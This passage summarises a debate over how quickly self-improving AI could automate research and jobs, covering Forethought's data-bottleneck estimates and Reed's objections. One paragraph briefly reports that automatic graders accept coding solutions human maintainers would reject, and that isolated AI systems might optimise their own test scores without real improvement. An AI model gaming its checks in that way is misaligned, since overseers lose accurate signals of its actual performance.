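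Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on virtual tasks could also work on real ones, even if a network trained on those tasks would not. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the algorithm behind the program AlphaZero learned both games. The transformer, first developed for text, also works for images and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for survival on the savanna, but people also use it to study string theory.

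Forethought expects data problems to slow progress. AI systems would understand their own inventions less well than older techniques, because nobody would have written millions of explanations of the new ones. They would also have to create training examples better than any human expert could provide. In Forethought's illustration, an advance that would otherwise take four months takes six, and the next takes a month and a half instead of one. Each step takes 50 percent longer, but progress still speeds up. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the total time. It is less confident about the period before AI systems match human AI researchers, when it thinks a lack of data might cause a significant delay.

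The improved systems would still need real data to learn a job. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the recordings would provide about 300 years of experience per occupation. Something that happens to a worker once in 30 years would appear about ten times. But four months of recordings cannot show how a five-year project turns out, however many people make them. Companies may also refuse to share their data. Even so, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

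In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that much of this data exists. Text usually describes a job without recording the steps, so learning a job from text is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner gains nothing where no relevant data exists. Some facts, such as whether customers will buy a new product, don't exist until people respond to the product. Reed also argues that AI systems cut off from the world could not tell real improvement from better scores on their own tests. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular coding benchmark.

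Much of this disagreement is one of degree. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results, Lee accepts that simulation is useful, and Forethought accepts that learning a job takes real data. Lee expects AI systems to gather data by the same slow methods as everyone else, whereas Forethought thinks a few months could be enough.

They do disagree about whether a learning method refined on virtual tasks would learn physical and social tasks from as few examples as a person needs. The robots trained in simulation don't settle this, because they show that particular policies carry over to real machines, and Forethought's claim is about the method that produces policies. Researchers could test the claim by developing a method on software alone and then counting how many real trials a robot needs to learn an unfamiliar task.

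The dispute with Reed is about which data exist or can be collected quickly, which varies by task. Recording a robot's joint friction takes a minute. Data on Taiwan's troop positions exist but are hidden. The public's reaction to an unseen product does not exist yet, and a company can learn it only by showing people the product.
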